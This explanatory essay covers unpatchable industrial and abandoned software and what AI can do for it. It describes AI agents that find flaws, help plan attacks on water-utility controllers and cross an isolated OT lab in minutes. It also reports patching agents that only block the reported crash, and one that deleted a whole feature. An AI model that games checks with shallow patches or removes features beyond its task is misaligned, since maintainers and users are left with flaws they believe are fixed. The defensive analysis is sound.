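A controller may stay in place as long as the pump it runs, which can be twenty or thirty years, compared with about five for an office laptop. Owners keep it because it still works and replacing it means rewiring, reprogramming and testing. The maker often stops supporting it well before it is replaced.

While a vendor still supports a device, updates usually have to wait for a planned shutdown. If a waterworks with a single pump shuts down once a year for maintenance, a fix that arrives at a random time waits six months on average and up to a year. In a plant that runs for three years between shutdowns, the average wait is eighteen months.

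Changes to equipment that can injure people need approval. The approval of an infusion pump, or of a controller that shuts off an overheating boiler, normally covers the tested version, so an update can mean testing again. Engineers have good reason to insist on this, since a controller that restarts with the wrong settings can do as much damage as an intruder. But approval doesn't prove that a device is secure. Tenable, a security company, summarised OT:ICEFALL, a 2022 study by its competitor Forescout, and listed the certification of vulnerable products among the things that make risks in operational technology hard to manage.

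A fix first has to reach the device's maker. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes a flaw in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server firmware (the software a maker builds into a device). Anthropic found the flaw with an internal research model and helped patch it, but warned that the fix could take months to reach running machines.

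Makers of industrial products face the same delay. On 21 October 2026, the day of the PHP release, the developers of Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, fixed a critical flaw called Node2Shell. gHale (2026), in *Siemens Updates Industrial Automation Software Products*, reported an update for the affected Siemens products on 19 November, 29 days later. That is quick for this industry, but the plants that use the products could only then start planning to install it.

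Sometimes the component's maker has no patch to give device makers. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Broadcom Wi-Fi Flaw Lets Attackers in Range Run Code as Root* (2026) describes a flaw in Broadcom's Wi-Fi software that lets someone within radio range take over a router without the Wi-Fi password. In October the flaw had neither a patch nor a CVE number.

Even new devices often ship with outdated software. A 2024 study reported by Business Wire examined the firmware of five routers made for industrial and other connected equipment. Each contained 662 components on average. Among 25 common ones, the average open-source component was five and a half years old and more than four years behind the latest release. Five routers are a small sample, but the result resembles what Black Duck found in commercial software.

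### What a TCP/IP stack is

Every device on a network needs code that splits messages into packets, addresses them and reassembles those that arrive. Most of this work follows two sets of rules, TCP and IP. According to eSecurity Planet's *New TCP/IP Vulnerabilities Expose IoT, OT Systems*, TCP handles the transport of packets and IP determines where they go. The code that follows these rules is called a TCP/IP stack because it works in layers, one on top of another.

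Writing a network stack, the software that handles a device's network traffic, is difficult, so makers of small devices usually buy or copy one. The same flaw can therefore appear in a printer, a heart monitor and a gas turbine from three unrelated firms. Flaws in a stack are also more dangerous than most, because the stack has to process messages from unknown senders before the device can ask for a password.

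### Forescout's ninety-hour search

On 12 November 2026 Forescout, the security company whose chief executive argues for containing old equipment, published a test of AI on these stacks. The researchers wanted to know what they, or an attacker, could find with generally available models and little money. According to Pogorelec's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* (2026), they built a system around Anthropic's Claude models and existing security tools and ran it on ten stacks, seven of which they had studied by hand a few years before. They had source code for some stacks and only the compiled code that runs on the device for others.

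The system flagged suspicious code, judged whether an attacker could reach it, and then tried to confirm the flaw by running the software. Researchers could step in at the last stage.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Initial findings | 362 |
| Left after removing duplicates | 312 |
| Confirmed | 99 |
| Confirmed and previously unknown | 66 |
| New flaws reported to makers and maintainers | 54 |

Forescout rated about 34 of the new flaws (52%) as high or critical severity. About two thirds of the 312 candidates were not confirmed. This false-alarm rate is much higher than the one on Anthropic's dashboard, but Forescout counts everything the scanners flagged, while Anthropic's outside firms see candidates that Claude has already examined.

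The automated analysis took about 10 hours and the checking about 80, or roughly 15 minutes per candidate. Forescout compares these 90 hours with about nine months of manual code analysis in its earlier project. *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (Geller, 2026) repeats the comparison, which somewhat overstates the AI's advantage because the 90 hours leave out the time spent building the system. The researchers also built it from records of past flaws in such software, and somebody starting without that experience would need longer. But now that the system exists, running it on an eleventh stack should take little more effort than running it on the tenth.

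Model costs were $1,200 to $2,300, or $12 to $23 per confirmed flaw, excluding researchers' wages. According to Sugue (2026), in *AI cuts networking flaw hunting to 90 hours*, compiled software cost about six times as much to analyse as source code and took twice as long. Makers of discontinued devices seldom publish their source code, so the higher cost applies to much abandoned equipment, but it is still too low to deter many attackers.

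#### The flaws the system missed

The system also rediscovered 40% of the known flaws in these stacks. If the 33 confirmed flaws that were not new make up that 40%, there were about 82 known flaws, and the system missed about 50.

If the system finds 40% of all flaws, the 99 it found suggest a total of roughly 250. People and the system together have found about 150, which leaves roughly 100 undiscovered. The real number is probably higher, because the researchers built the system with knowledge of the earlier flaws, so it should do worse on unfamiliar ones. Even after two thorough searches, these old stacks probably still contain many flaws that no one has found.

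The 40% figure is also evidence about rediscovery, and it is about three times the rate that Herr and colleagues measured for browsers and similar software. It overstates the chance that an unrelated attacker would find a given flaw, for the same reason as before, and applies only to attackers who search these stacks. Even so, Herr's rate now looks too low for embedded software that nobody repairs.

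#### What happened to the findings

Forescout reported 54 of the 66 new flaws. Pogorelec describes discontinued devices with "no vendor left to patch them", which may explain why Forescout did not report some of the other 12. Reporting a flaw to the maker of a software stack may also not help if the device's manufacturer has closed.

By 16 November, Siemens had identified affected controllers in three of its building-automation lines, APOGEE, Desigo and TALON, which control systems such as heating and ventilation. Other manufacturers were still investigating. Once the affected products are named, building owners can act before an update exists.

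GCVE, a public database of software flaws, lists a 2021 flaw in Nucleus, a stack that Siemens owns, and gives repaired versions for Siemens's APOGEE and TALON controllers. For another Nucleus flaw from that year, GCVE lists repaired versions of Desigo and TALON products but describes every version of the older Nucleus NET package as affected. Siemens could write fixes for its own controllers, but another company that had built a device on Nucleus NET would have had to move to a newer stack, which is a big job for a product it no longer sells.

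### What Project Memoria's 97 flaws led to

In Project Memoria, an earlier manual search that began in 2020 and lasted 18 months, Forescout and several partners found 97 flaws in 14 stacks. The stacks were about 18 years old on average but still under active development, so there was usually somebody to write a fix. Forescout's *Concluding Project Memoria* reports what happened further down the supply chain after the flaws became public.

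Forescout identified 422 device makers that might be using the flawed stacks, but only 81 published any response. Of those, 41 said their products were unaffected, 36 confirmed that theirs were affected and four were still checking. Of the affected makers, ten said they would not provide patches and three were still working on them, which leaves 23 that had patched.

SecurityWeek's *Nearly 100 TCP/IP Stack Vulnerabilities Found During 18-Month Research Project* repeats Forescout's conclusion that only 5.5% of potentially affected makers (23 of 422) had patched. That figure probably makes the situation look worse than it was, because many of the 422 had nothing to patch. Nearly half of the makers that gave a definite answer were affected. If the same share holds for the silent ones, about 200 makers had flawed products and about 12% of them patched. Some of the silent makers may have told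 their customers privately. But makers with unaffected products have a good reason to say so publicly, so the share of affected makers may be higher among the silent ones.

Forescout made this count soon after the last group of flaws became public, so it misses later patches. Schneider Electric, a large maker of industrial equipment, took 308 days to publish patches for one group. But the ten refusals are unlikely to have changed, and they came only from companies that replied. More than a quarter of the publicly known affected makers were leaving their customers without a fix.

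Forescout found about 250,000 affected devices on its customers' networks. The average organisation had 200, and the average healthcare organisation had almost 500, from about 12 makers. A hospital's staff would have to follow each maker's announcements and learn how to install its update, and some makers would never release one.

Owners can be slow to patch a device even when it is easy to reach and the danger is public. In 2024 Forescout found 704,000 DrayTek routers exposed to the internet. Nearly 40% were still vulnerable to flaws similar to those identified two years earlier, which CISA had listed as exploited. Forescout also found 14 new flaws affecting 24 models, 11 of them past end of life.

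#### Fixes that nobody announced

Project Memoria shows that a silent fix works badly for a component inside other companies' products, though it can work well for a phone that updates itself.

IPnet is the network stack in VxWorks, an operating system for embedded devices. MITRE's *TID-202*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to embedded devices, quotes an estimate that more than 2 billion devices use VxWorks. In 2016 the security company Exodus Intelligence found a flaw in IPnet. The flaw was patched but got no CVE number. Forescout found it again in 2020 and, with help from CERT/CC, spent months convincing VxWorks' owner, Wind River, to assign one. Tenable rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10.

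Once the flaw had a CVE number, manufacturers began checking their products. ABB, Rockwell and Siemens published notices about industrial controllers and gas turbines, and BD and GE Healthcare about medical devices. For five years these companies had been selling or supporting vulnerable equipment without knowing that a fix existed. According to Forescout, such flaws "tend to be rediscovered again and again", as this one was, so the silence probably hid it from manufacturers more than from attackers.

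### Four old flaws in EPICS

EPICS (Experimental Physics and Industrial Control System) is free software that laboratories use to run particle accelerators and other large instruments. In October 2026, CISA disclosed four flaws in its core, EPICS Base. According to *Long-Hidden Flaws Patched in EPICS Research Facility Control Software* (Kovacs, 2026), one was critical and could let an attacker run commands, and the flaws could crash processes at accelerators and fusion laboratories.

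Cipher, an autonomous research system built by the company Causal Security, took 3 hours and 49 minutes to find vulnerabilities in the control software EPICS that were between 14.5 and 31.5 years old. *AI uncovers decades-old vulnerabilities in EPICS software* (The IT Nerd, 2026) quotes these figures from Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, another security company. Cipher started without any knowledge of EPICS. This matters more than its speed, because the months an outsider would need to understand specialist software used to partly protect it.

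The fixes are available in EPICS Base 7.0.11 and supported backports. But Krell says laboratories freeze their installations for years at a time, because rebuilding a control system means stopping the experiments. Many accelerators already stop for scheduled maintenance, when laboratories could install the fixes. Testing is harder, because each laboratory has written its own programs on top of EPICS and must check that they still work before the beam comes back on.

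These laboratories can use the discovery in a way that the owner of an orphaned router can't, because they have a maintained project, skilled staff and a scheduled shutdown. Until then, Krell recommends letting only authorised machines on the control network communicate with the controllers. This would remain good advice after the update, since repairing all four flaws would not change the fact that one of EPICS's protocols grants access according to the identity of the user and computer, without cryptographic proof of either.

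### Attacks that needed no flaw

Many industrial devices carry out any command that reaches them. Their designers assumed that only plant staff would be on the network, so they left out logins or encryption. Security specialists call such equipment "insecure by design". In conference slides, Dos Santos (2023), Forescout's head of research, called the lack of basic controls the biggest security problem in operational technology and said several kinds of malware had exploited it. OT:ICEFALL catalogued 56 weaknesses of this sort. Because a small code fix won't add a missing login, many owners will have to accept the weakness until they replace the device.

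Some well-known attacks show how little software flaws may matter. In December 2015, intruders used stolen passwords to open circuit breakers at Ukrainian power companies, cutting off about 225,000 customers for several hours. In November 2023, attackers took over a controller at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The controller was reachable from the internet and was of a type that shipped with a default password. In January 2024, malware called FrostyGoop cut the heating to more than 600 apartment buildings in the Ukrainian city of Lviv. A Forescout post republished by SecuritySenses says that the malware used Modbus, a standard protocol for industrial devices, to send the heating controllers ordinary commands with harmful contents. Forescout has also analysed attacks on refrigeration controls in France that caused physical and financial damage without any malware.

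In the 2017 Triton attack on a Saudi petrochemical plant, the attackers used a previously unknown flaw in the controllers that shut the plant down in an emergency. Of these five cases, it is the only one known to have depended on a flaw in the industrial equipment itself, although the Lviv attackers may have entered through a flaw in a router. Five famous cases are not a representative sample, and investigators often never learn how an intruder got in. But patching every controller in Ukraine probably would not have prevented either of the two attacks there.

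The flaws that AI finds in controllers add less risk than their severity scores indicate, at least where an attacker on the network could already do the same damage with a normal command. Flaws in devices that check passwords, or in equipment at the edge of the network, add much more.

AI may also help attackers with work that used to require an engineer. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) describes tests in which Claude could help someone plan attacks on controllers that water utilities use. Knowing which command would damage a particular pump once took experience with pumps, which gave some protection to small plants that nobody had bothered to study.

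### How well containment works

Isolation, blocking and monitoring are the usual ways to protect a machine that can't be patched. Unlike patching, all three also help against attacks that don't exploit a flaw.

#### Isolation

Limiting which machines can reach the controller would have stopped the Aliquippa attack, since the intruders could not have connected from the internet. It also costs less than replacing the equipment.

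Yet many owners have not taken even the first step. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* that the number of industrial systems Censys found online rose 4% in nine months. Geller (2026) writes in *Internet exposure of AI tools, ICS devices continues to grow* that neither published flaws nor hacking campaigns had reduced exposure much. Some owners may have disconnected devices while others connected new ones, so the rise doesn't show that every warning failed. But it is some evidence that publishing flaws won't by itself persuade owners to isolate old equipment.

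A plant that tries to isolate its equipment has to decide which connections to keep. Forty devices form 780 possible pairs (40 × 39/2), of which perhaps 60 need to communicate. Staff can find most of these by watching the traffic for a month, but they will miss a backup that runs once a year. Blocking a needed connection may stop a pump. Isolation may also end remote maintenance, so that a contractor who used to log in has to drive to the plant. Updates take longer to install, which is a drawback for equipment that still receives them.

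The connections that remain are weak points. Old equipment often has only a serial port, which predates modern networks, so plants use a small converter to connect it to one. Forescout's *BRIDGE:BREAK* reports 22 new flaws in converters from Lantronix and Silex. It also reports tens of thousands of converters from major makers exposed online, though these do not necessarily have the same flaws. An intruder who controls a converter can alter readings on their way to the control room, so a waterworks gets little protection from putting an unpatched controller behind an unpatched converter.

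Isolation also slows an intruder less than it used to. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes tests by the consulting firm Booz Allen in an industrial laboratory cut off from outside networks. AI models achieved every objective in eight scenarios. In one, they got from a breached outer defence to the control network in just over 16 minutes, and when something blocked them they tried another way. Because that run took place in a laboratory and began after the outer defence had been breached, it doesn't show how hard a real plant is to enter. It does suggest that defenders can no longer rely on an internal barrier to delay an intruder for a day or two.

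#### Blocking attack traffic

A filter like the one CrowdSec built for PHP2Shell can also protect old industrial equipment. It is especially useful there because one rule for a flaw in a shared stack can protect products from dozens of makers, including those that have gone out of business. This is one of the few ways that finding a flaw helps the owner of a device that will never get a patch, but it works only if someone discloses enough detail to write the rule.

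The owner still needs a filter between the attacker and the device. The filter doesn't protect against flaws that nobody has reported, and it wouldn't have recognised FrostyGoop's messages as an attack because they didn't exploit a flaw. To stop such messages, a plant would need its own rules, written by someone who knows the boiler, such as refusing any command that sets it below a certain temperature.

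A filter that blocks the wrong message can do more harm in a plant than in an office, because the message might be the command that closes a valve. Operators therefore often set these filters to raise an alarm about a suspicious message instead of blocking it.

#### Monitoring

Industrial networks are well suited to monitoring because the same machines exchange the same kinds of messages every day, so a new connection or an unusual command stands out more than it would on an office network. Forescout recommends watching the traffic between devices inside the plant and notes that converters often escape normal security monitoring.

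If an attacker can reach the controllers in 16 minutes, an alarm that nobody reads until the next morning comes too late to prevent damage. Keeping one person on watch at all hours takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs even before covering holidays and illness. A large power company can afford that, but a town with two water engineers can't, and would have to pay an outside service that may not know the plant. AI could take over some of the watching. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers, Taps 11 Firms*, reports on a programme that brings Claude to defenders of operational technology, but the programme began only in October.

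Operators may notice an attack and still be unable to stop it. In the 2015 attack on Ukrainian power companies, operators at one company watched the cursor move across their screens as the attackers opened the breakers. The attackers had also disabled converters at the substations, so staff could not close the breakers remotely. They drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within hours. They could do this because some of the old equipment still had manual controls, which the attackers could not reach over the network.

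## Whether AI can do the missing maintainer's work

Isolating an old controller leaves its flaws in place. To remove them, someone has to do a maintainer's job, which means writing a fix, showing that it removes the flaw and breaks nothing else, releasing it, and getting people to adopt it. AI systems now write fixes in minutes for a few dollars, but they are much less reliable at showing that a fix is correct. Release and adoption depend on who controls the place where users get their software, which better models don't change.

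### Writing a fix

The first large public test was the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, for which the organisers planted 63 flaws in open-source programs. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven teams' systems found 54 of them and patched 43, taking 45 minutes per patch on average. The systems patched 80% of the flaws they found, while the often-repeated patch rate of 68% is a share of all 63.

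Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a successful task could be a proof that a flaw was real, a patch, a verdict on someone else's bug report, or a bundle of these, so the cost of $152 per task is not the price of a patch. The teams spent a total of $359,000 on computing and models, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one of them patched. A single good system would have cost less, because the seven teams duplicated one another's work.

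The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, with patches for 11. Cen Zhang, Younggi Park and colleagues (2026), in *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)*, count 25, with 12 patched. All 11 patches in DARPA's count were for Java programs. None of the six unplanted flaws in C programs was patched, although the systems had done about equally well in both languages on the planted flaws. Six is a small sample, but wolfSSL, PHP and the software on most embedded devices are written in C.

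DARPA then offered the finalists $1.4 million to use their systems on important software, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that they had found 83 more flaws by March 2026. By then, AI companies were working on a larger scale. *Look Here, Then Decide* (De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) mentions a run in which an OpenAI model confirmed 948 flaws in the Linux kernel and wrote patches for them. Each flaw would have let somebody with limited access to a machine gain more control over it. The run cost about $1.2 million, or $1,280 per flaw. A few hundred businesses that depend on the same abandoned program could easily share a bill of that size.

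AI-written fixes have been going into real projects for more than a year. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that its repair agent, CodeMender, had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, some of them to programs of 4.5 million lines. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) looked for such fixes across GitHub by searching the code changes cited in 35,774 security advisories for signs of AI tools, such as a line crediting Claude as co-author. It found 469 advisories with such signs, after excluding 29 in which "Devin" was a person rather than the AI agent.

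Advisories whose fixes credited an AI tool made up 1.0% of all advisories in 2025 and 4.1% in the first nine months of 2026, with the monthly share reaching 6% to 10% by the summer. The true share is probably higher, because many developers don't credit their tools. About half of the 469 advisories concerned high or critical flaws, a similar share to other advisories. GitHub took an average of 22 days to review them, not clearly different from the 19 days for others published in the same months. The study measured this review time but didn't assess the quality of the fixes. It also covered only projects that had someone to accept the change.

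### How a wrong patch passes its tests

Reports of flaws often come with a file or message that makes the program crash. A patch can block that one input without fixing the mistake that caused the crash, so it can pass the obvious test of sending the same input again.

*PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. mruby translates a program into simpler instructions, which an interpreter then runs. In certain cases the translator arranged data differently from the way the interpreter expected, and the interpreter crashed. mruby's developers corrected the translator. An AI agent instead added a check at the point of the crash. This stopped the reported crash, but the translator still produced faulty instructions. Other operations could still fail in the same way, and sometimes the program continued with the wrong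 data without warning.

To find out how common this is, the researchers built a test of 213 flaws from 32 C and C++ projects, choosing flaws whose proper repair lies away from the place where the program crashes. They also moved each flaw into a newer version of its project and rewrote the surrounding code, so that a model couldn't just reproduce the historical fix from its training data. On an older test without this precaution, about a quarter of the agents' patches were nearly identical to the developers' own.

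A patch had to stop the reported crash and dozens of variations on it, give the same results as a correct repair on ordinary files, and pass the project's own tests. The table gives the results for four of the eleven agents.

| Agent | Stopped the reported crash | Passed every check |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis, winner of DARPA's final | 92.0% | 48.4% |
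| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 42.3% |
| Average of all eleven | 83.1% | 45.3% |

The whole experiment cost about $6,500, or less than $3 per attempt. Giving the best agent five times the budget raised its score only from 59.2% to 61.5%. Sixty-seven of the 213 tasks were not solved by any agent.

About half of the faulty patches that passed the simple crash test were like the mruby patch, adding a guard near the crash without fixing the cause. Others changed a later step and altered the program's output, or made the program reject files it should accept. One agent prevented a crash in a network tool by deleting the whole feature that contained it. Manual review found that even among the best agent's patches that passed every check, 7% left part of the cause in place.

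The planted flaws in DARPA's final show the same weakness, though many were simple and ordinary flaws should be easier than the ones the researchers picked for their misleading crashes. Cen Zhang and colleagues ran two basic patching tools on the planted flaws and had two experts read the patches that passed all automatic checks. The experts rejected 38% of one tool's patches and 46% of the other's. One patch gave an image the wrong colours along its edges, and several dealt with an endless loop by stopping it after a fixed number of rounds. The better contest systems, which did more checking of their own, still got 16% to 21% wrong. *ATLANTIS* (2025) reports that the winning system submitted plausible patches for 42 flaws and that the organisers accepted 31 of them.

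A study from the password-manager company 1Password has the worst results. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six complicated flaws disclosed between March and May 2026. According to noze's *Model-generated patches*, 26.0% of the 6,080 patches removed the flaw cleanly, 20.1% removed it but changed how the program behaved, and 53.9% failed or added a new flaw. These figures exclude 400 more attempts that the researchers discarded because their checks flagged them for looking up the real fix.

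These figures call for caution because the researchers deliberately gave the models wrong or incomplete information in some attempts, as a hurried developer might, and used the same two models to grade the patches. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* acknowledges that these conditions may have worsened the tools' performance. TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* reports that better guidance improved the results.

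#### Results from working projects

Patches in everyday use seem to do much better. Lbath and colleagues report that in OpenAI's Defense Factory, which repairs code for partner companies, people later reverted only 0.53% of the fixes. Maintainers accepted 69% of the patches from Patch the Planet. The difference is partly because people had checked many of these patches before merging them, and many of the flaws were probably simpler.

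But people undo a fix only if they notice something wrong. Staff will notice the same day if a patch breaks their company's billing, but when a patch blocks one attack and leaves another open, everything works as before and nobody has a reason to look again. So the rate of undone fixes is good evidence that the patches rarely break things, but weak evidence that they remove the flaws.

Google relies on people for this last check. Since July 2026, CodeMender has been writing patches for flaws found by OSS-Fuzz, Google's free service that tests open-source programs by feeding them huge numbers of unusual inputs. Kilian and Ingram (2026) explain in *From Finding to Fixing* that CodeMender tests whether each patch compiles, stops the crash and passes the project's tests, and a Google engineer then reads it. They describe this review as temporary. Projects that restrict AI-written code get no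 patches. Poireault (2026) reports in *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* that Google also sells CodeMender as a service, which tests a suspected flaw by attacking a sealed-off copy of the program that the customer controls.

C and C++ projects already signed up for OSS-Fuzz automatically get CodeMender's patches. So if a project's maintainer has left, CodeMender may write a good fix and attach it to a private report that nobody opens.

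#### Checking a program that nobody knows

PatchBench could detect a patch that changed a program's behaviour because the researchers had a correct repair to compare it with. In real use there is no such repair, so a maintainer relies on knowing what the program is supposed to do. This knowledge is harder to replace than the ability to write code.

Abandoned software has the advantage that its users mostly want it to keep behaving exactly as it does, so a tester can run the old and patched versions on thousands of ordinary files and treat any difference as a warning. Shen and colleagues suggest this method for cases where there is no correct repair to compare against, but note that it fails when a proper fix has to change the program's behaviour. In the mruby case, the corrected translator gives different results from the old one, so a tester who didn't know the program might mistake the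 correct patch for a faulty one.

Somebody still has to review the patches, though this may take less time than people expect. In the study of DARPA's final, the model charges for one of the basic tools were about $120, and checking its 53 surviving patches took one person-week, or about 45 minutes each. At that rate, one person could review patches for Nesbitt's 110 advisories without a fixed version in about two working weeks. Real flaws in unfamiliar code would take longer than planted ones, but even ten times the effort would come to about five months. So a shortage of programmers doesn't explain why these flaws are still open.

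### Releasing the fix

When the owner of the account that publishes updates is gone, a fix can reach the program's users in four ways.

Anyone can publish a fork under a new name without permission, and AI reduces the work of maintaining it. But a fork helps only the people who hear of it and switch, and developers are slow to switch. Automatically proposing the change to them could speed this up. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which projects accepted 65% of automated security updates to their libraries, and only 3% of the updates broke anything. However, switching to a fork requires more trust than installing the next version from a familiar source. When forks take little work, a user may also find a dozen copies, each presented as the repaired one, and an attacker can publish one as easily as a volunteer can.

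A registry can instead transfer an abandoned package's name to a new owner. PyPI, Python's main registry, will consider this if nobody can reach the current owner, the project has had no release for a year, and the applicant has already improved a copy of it. Every program that accepts updates from the old name can then receive the fix. An AI system doesn't make this decision safer, because the registry still has to choose a person or company to hold the account and is responsible for that choice if the new owner adds a backdoor, as Jia Tan did to XZ Utils.

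Linux distributions have the most workable arrangement. A Debian developer can upload a patch to a package that someone else maintains, and users get it with their normal updates. The developer's authority comes from Debian, so the original author doesn't have to respond. An AI system could prepare these patches for a developer to check and sign. But a patch reaches only copies installed from Debian, not copies of the same library inside a router or downloaded from npm.

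Companies also sell fixes for software that its developers have dropped, as CloudLinux did for old versions of PHP. This works if enough customers use the same software. Suppose, for illustration, that a fix costs $2,000 to write and test. A thousand customers would pay $2 each, but five would have to pay $400 each for every flaw. If AI cut the cost to $200, those five would pay $40 each, which a small firm might accept. AI could therefore help most with products too obscure for anybody to support profitably today. The seller would still be responsible for a patch it may not fully understand.

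### Old versions and lost source code

Adapting an existing fix to an older version, known as backporting, makes the AI's work much easier to check. The AI has a correct repair to follow, because the project's developers have already found the cause and decided how the program should behave. Lbath and colleagues report that Linux developers accepted every backport submitted to them from one such system, PortGPT, which can also run on models that anybody can download. AI could therefore probably write the fix for the office server on Debian 12, but neither Debian nor the original project has agreed to publish it.

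Old commercial products are harder to repair because users have only the finished program, not the source code that programmers write and edit. Programmers can still change the finished program directly. In November 2017 Microsoft repaired a flaw in the Equation Editor, an old part of Office. Specialists who compared the files concluded that somebody had altered the program by hand instead of rebuilding it, probably because the source code was no longer usable. Researchers soon found more flaws, and Microsoft removed the Equation Editor in January 2018.

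AI may make the source code recoverable. In October 2026, 404 Media reported that hobbyists were using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial video games, work that used to take teams of volunteers years. Rebuilt code can be tested far more reliably than a patch, because a programmer can compile it and compare the result with the original. If they match exactly, nothing is missing. The same approach could in principle recover the source code of a discontinued router's software, and somebody could then repair that software with ordinary tools.

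The legal position is uncertain. Software stays under copyright long after its maker stops maintaining it, and if the maker has closed, the rights may belong to a company that doesn't know it owns them. Publishing rebuilt source code could infringe those rights, even if the purpose is a security fix. A small patch that contains none of the original code carries less legal risk, which is one reason to prefer it. Many newer devices only install software that carries the maker's digital signature. If the signing key was lost when the company closed, even a correct patch won't install.

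### Rewriting the code or proving it safe

Many serious flaws in old software are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the space set aside for its data. C allows these errors, while newer languages such as Rust prevent most of them. According to Lbath and colleagues, memory errors fell from 76% of flaws in Google's Android in 2019 to below 20% in 2025, as developers moved to safer languages. This is some of the strongest evidence for any security measure, but it comes from new code in an actively maintained product.

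Using Rust for old C code means translating the code, which is the aim of DARPA's research programme TRACTOR ("Translating All C to Rust"). So far, AI systems have translated programs and libraries of a few thousand lines at most into safe Rust. Wireshark, one of the programs in the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, has 4.9 million lines. Translating a small library that reads one file format is feasible, and many abandoned packages are that size.

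A translation doesn't solve the release problem, because the result is a new program that users have to adopt and somebody has to maintain. Translation also leaves other kinds of mistakes in place. The wolfSSL flaw was an error in checking certificates, which a programmer can make in Rust too. Translating a controller's software also wouldn't add a login that its designers left out.

A mathematical proof can show that existing code is safe without replacing it. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written such proofs, which a computer program can check, for 123 open-source libraries. Similar work used to take experts years. The proofs cover 239 entry points, about two per library, and show that a small test program feeding data into the library cannot crash with a memory error.

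The proofs hold only for inputs up to a set size. A larger file could still cause a crash, and so could a part of the library that the test program doesn't use. The proofs also don't show that the library gives the right answer, so a proved certificate check could still accept a forged certificate. Lbath and colleagues add that failures in proved systems have mostly occurred where those systems connect to unproved code.

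Proofs suit abandoned software in one respect, which is that the code no longer changes. In an active project, each change can invalidate the proof, and somebody has to redo it. A proof for a library that nobody has touched for ten years stays valid as long as people build the library in the same way. A proof could also show the owner of a forty-line npm package that leaving it alone is safe, at least as far as crashes are concerned. If attempting a proof uncovers a flaw, somebody has to release the repair.

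### Removing the code

Deletion is the one remedy that needs nothing from the abandoned project. Chrome's developers can drop XSLT whether or not libxslt, the library behind it, has a maintainer. Citing security, they announced a plan in October 2025 to remove it gradually over the following two years. The feature has few users, but websites that still use it will have to change or stop working properly in Chrome.

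Linux developers have likewise dropped old drivers, the code that operates particular pieces of hardware, after reports of machine-found bugs. This protects users who had the code but didn't need it. It can also leave a few machines on unmaintained software, because anyone who still uses the hardware has to stay on an older kernel that will eventually stop getting fixes.

AI can help find code to remove. Lbath and colleagues report that one company used a model to remove a fifth of the OpenSSH code that a stranger can reach before logging in. OpenSSH is the standard program for controlling servers remotely. Other researchers removed 50% to 85% of the exposed parts of the Linux kernel by fitting it to a particular use. It is hard to know what people still need. When an agent in PatchBench deleted a feature to stop a crash, the researchers rightly counted the patch as a failure, but an owner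 who never used the feature might well choose it.

### What each remedy can reach

The remedies do very different amounts of good in the four situations that people call unmaintained.

| Remedy | Abandoned project | Old version of a maintained project | Maker has stopped support or closed | Operator cannot install the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | People who switch | People who switch | Devices that accept outside software | No |
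| New owner at the registry | Everybody who takes updates | Only if the new owner supports it | No | No |
| Distribution's own patch | Copies from that distribution | Copies in releases it still supports | No | No |
| Paid support | If enough customers pay | Yes, for popular versions | Seldom | Some servers |
| Change to the finished program | Seldom needed | Yes | Devices that accept it | Some servers |
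| Rust translation | Small libraries, if users switch | Seldom worthwhile | No | No |
| Proof of safety | Small libraries | Possible | Only with source code | Only as reassurance |
| Removal | Products that can do without it | Products that can do without it | Owner can retire it | Owner can switch off some features |

Old versions of maintained projects can benefit the most from AI because a correct fix already exists, the source code is usually public, and distributions and support companies already have ways to deliver patches. Abandoned open-source projects come next. AI can probably write most of the simpler fixes for them, but releasing those fixes is still the obstacle.

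The orphaned router is much worse off. A programmer might recover and repair its software, but an owner who never installed the maker's updates is unlikely to install a stranger's. Some hobbyists replace a router's software with an open-source system that still gets fixes, but this works only on certain models, suits only people who enjoy such work, and can leave the router unusable if something goes wrong.

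AI can do least for the pump that cannot stop, because somebody has already written the fix. Some Linux servers can take certain fixes while they are running, which is why the table lists them in the last column, but industrial controllers seldom can. Engineers could use AI to shorten the preparation by adapting only the lines that remove the flaw and testing the result on a spare controller before the yearly shutdown. A change of ten lines is easier to approve than a new version that alters ten thousand. The town would still need to keep the controller isolated until the shutdown.

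## Who has to act when support ends

AI can now prepare many of the missing fixes, but someone still has to be responsible for releasing them or taking the machine out of use. That could be the maker, the seller, the owner, volunteers, the government or whoever found the flaw. European law has begun to make makers responsible, and a US directive gives the responsibility to federal agencies that run unsupported network equipment. Neither does much for a family, small firm or town that already owns an unsupported machine.

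### Makers and sellers

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is the broadest rule so far. From 11 December 2027 it will apply to most hardware and software on the EU market that connects to a network or another device, though medical devices and cars have separate rules. For a stated support period, the maker must fix flaws without delay and supply the updates free. That period must reflect how long people are likely to use the product and be at least five years, unless the product's useful life is shorter. The maker must show buyers the month and year in which support ends, and must keep each security update available for at least ten years. A maker that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

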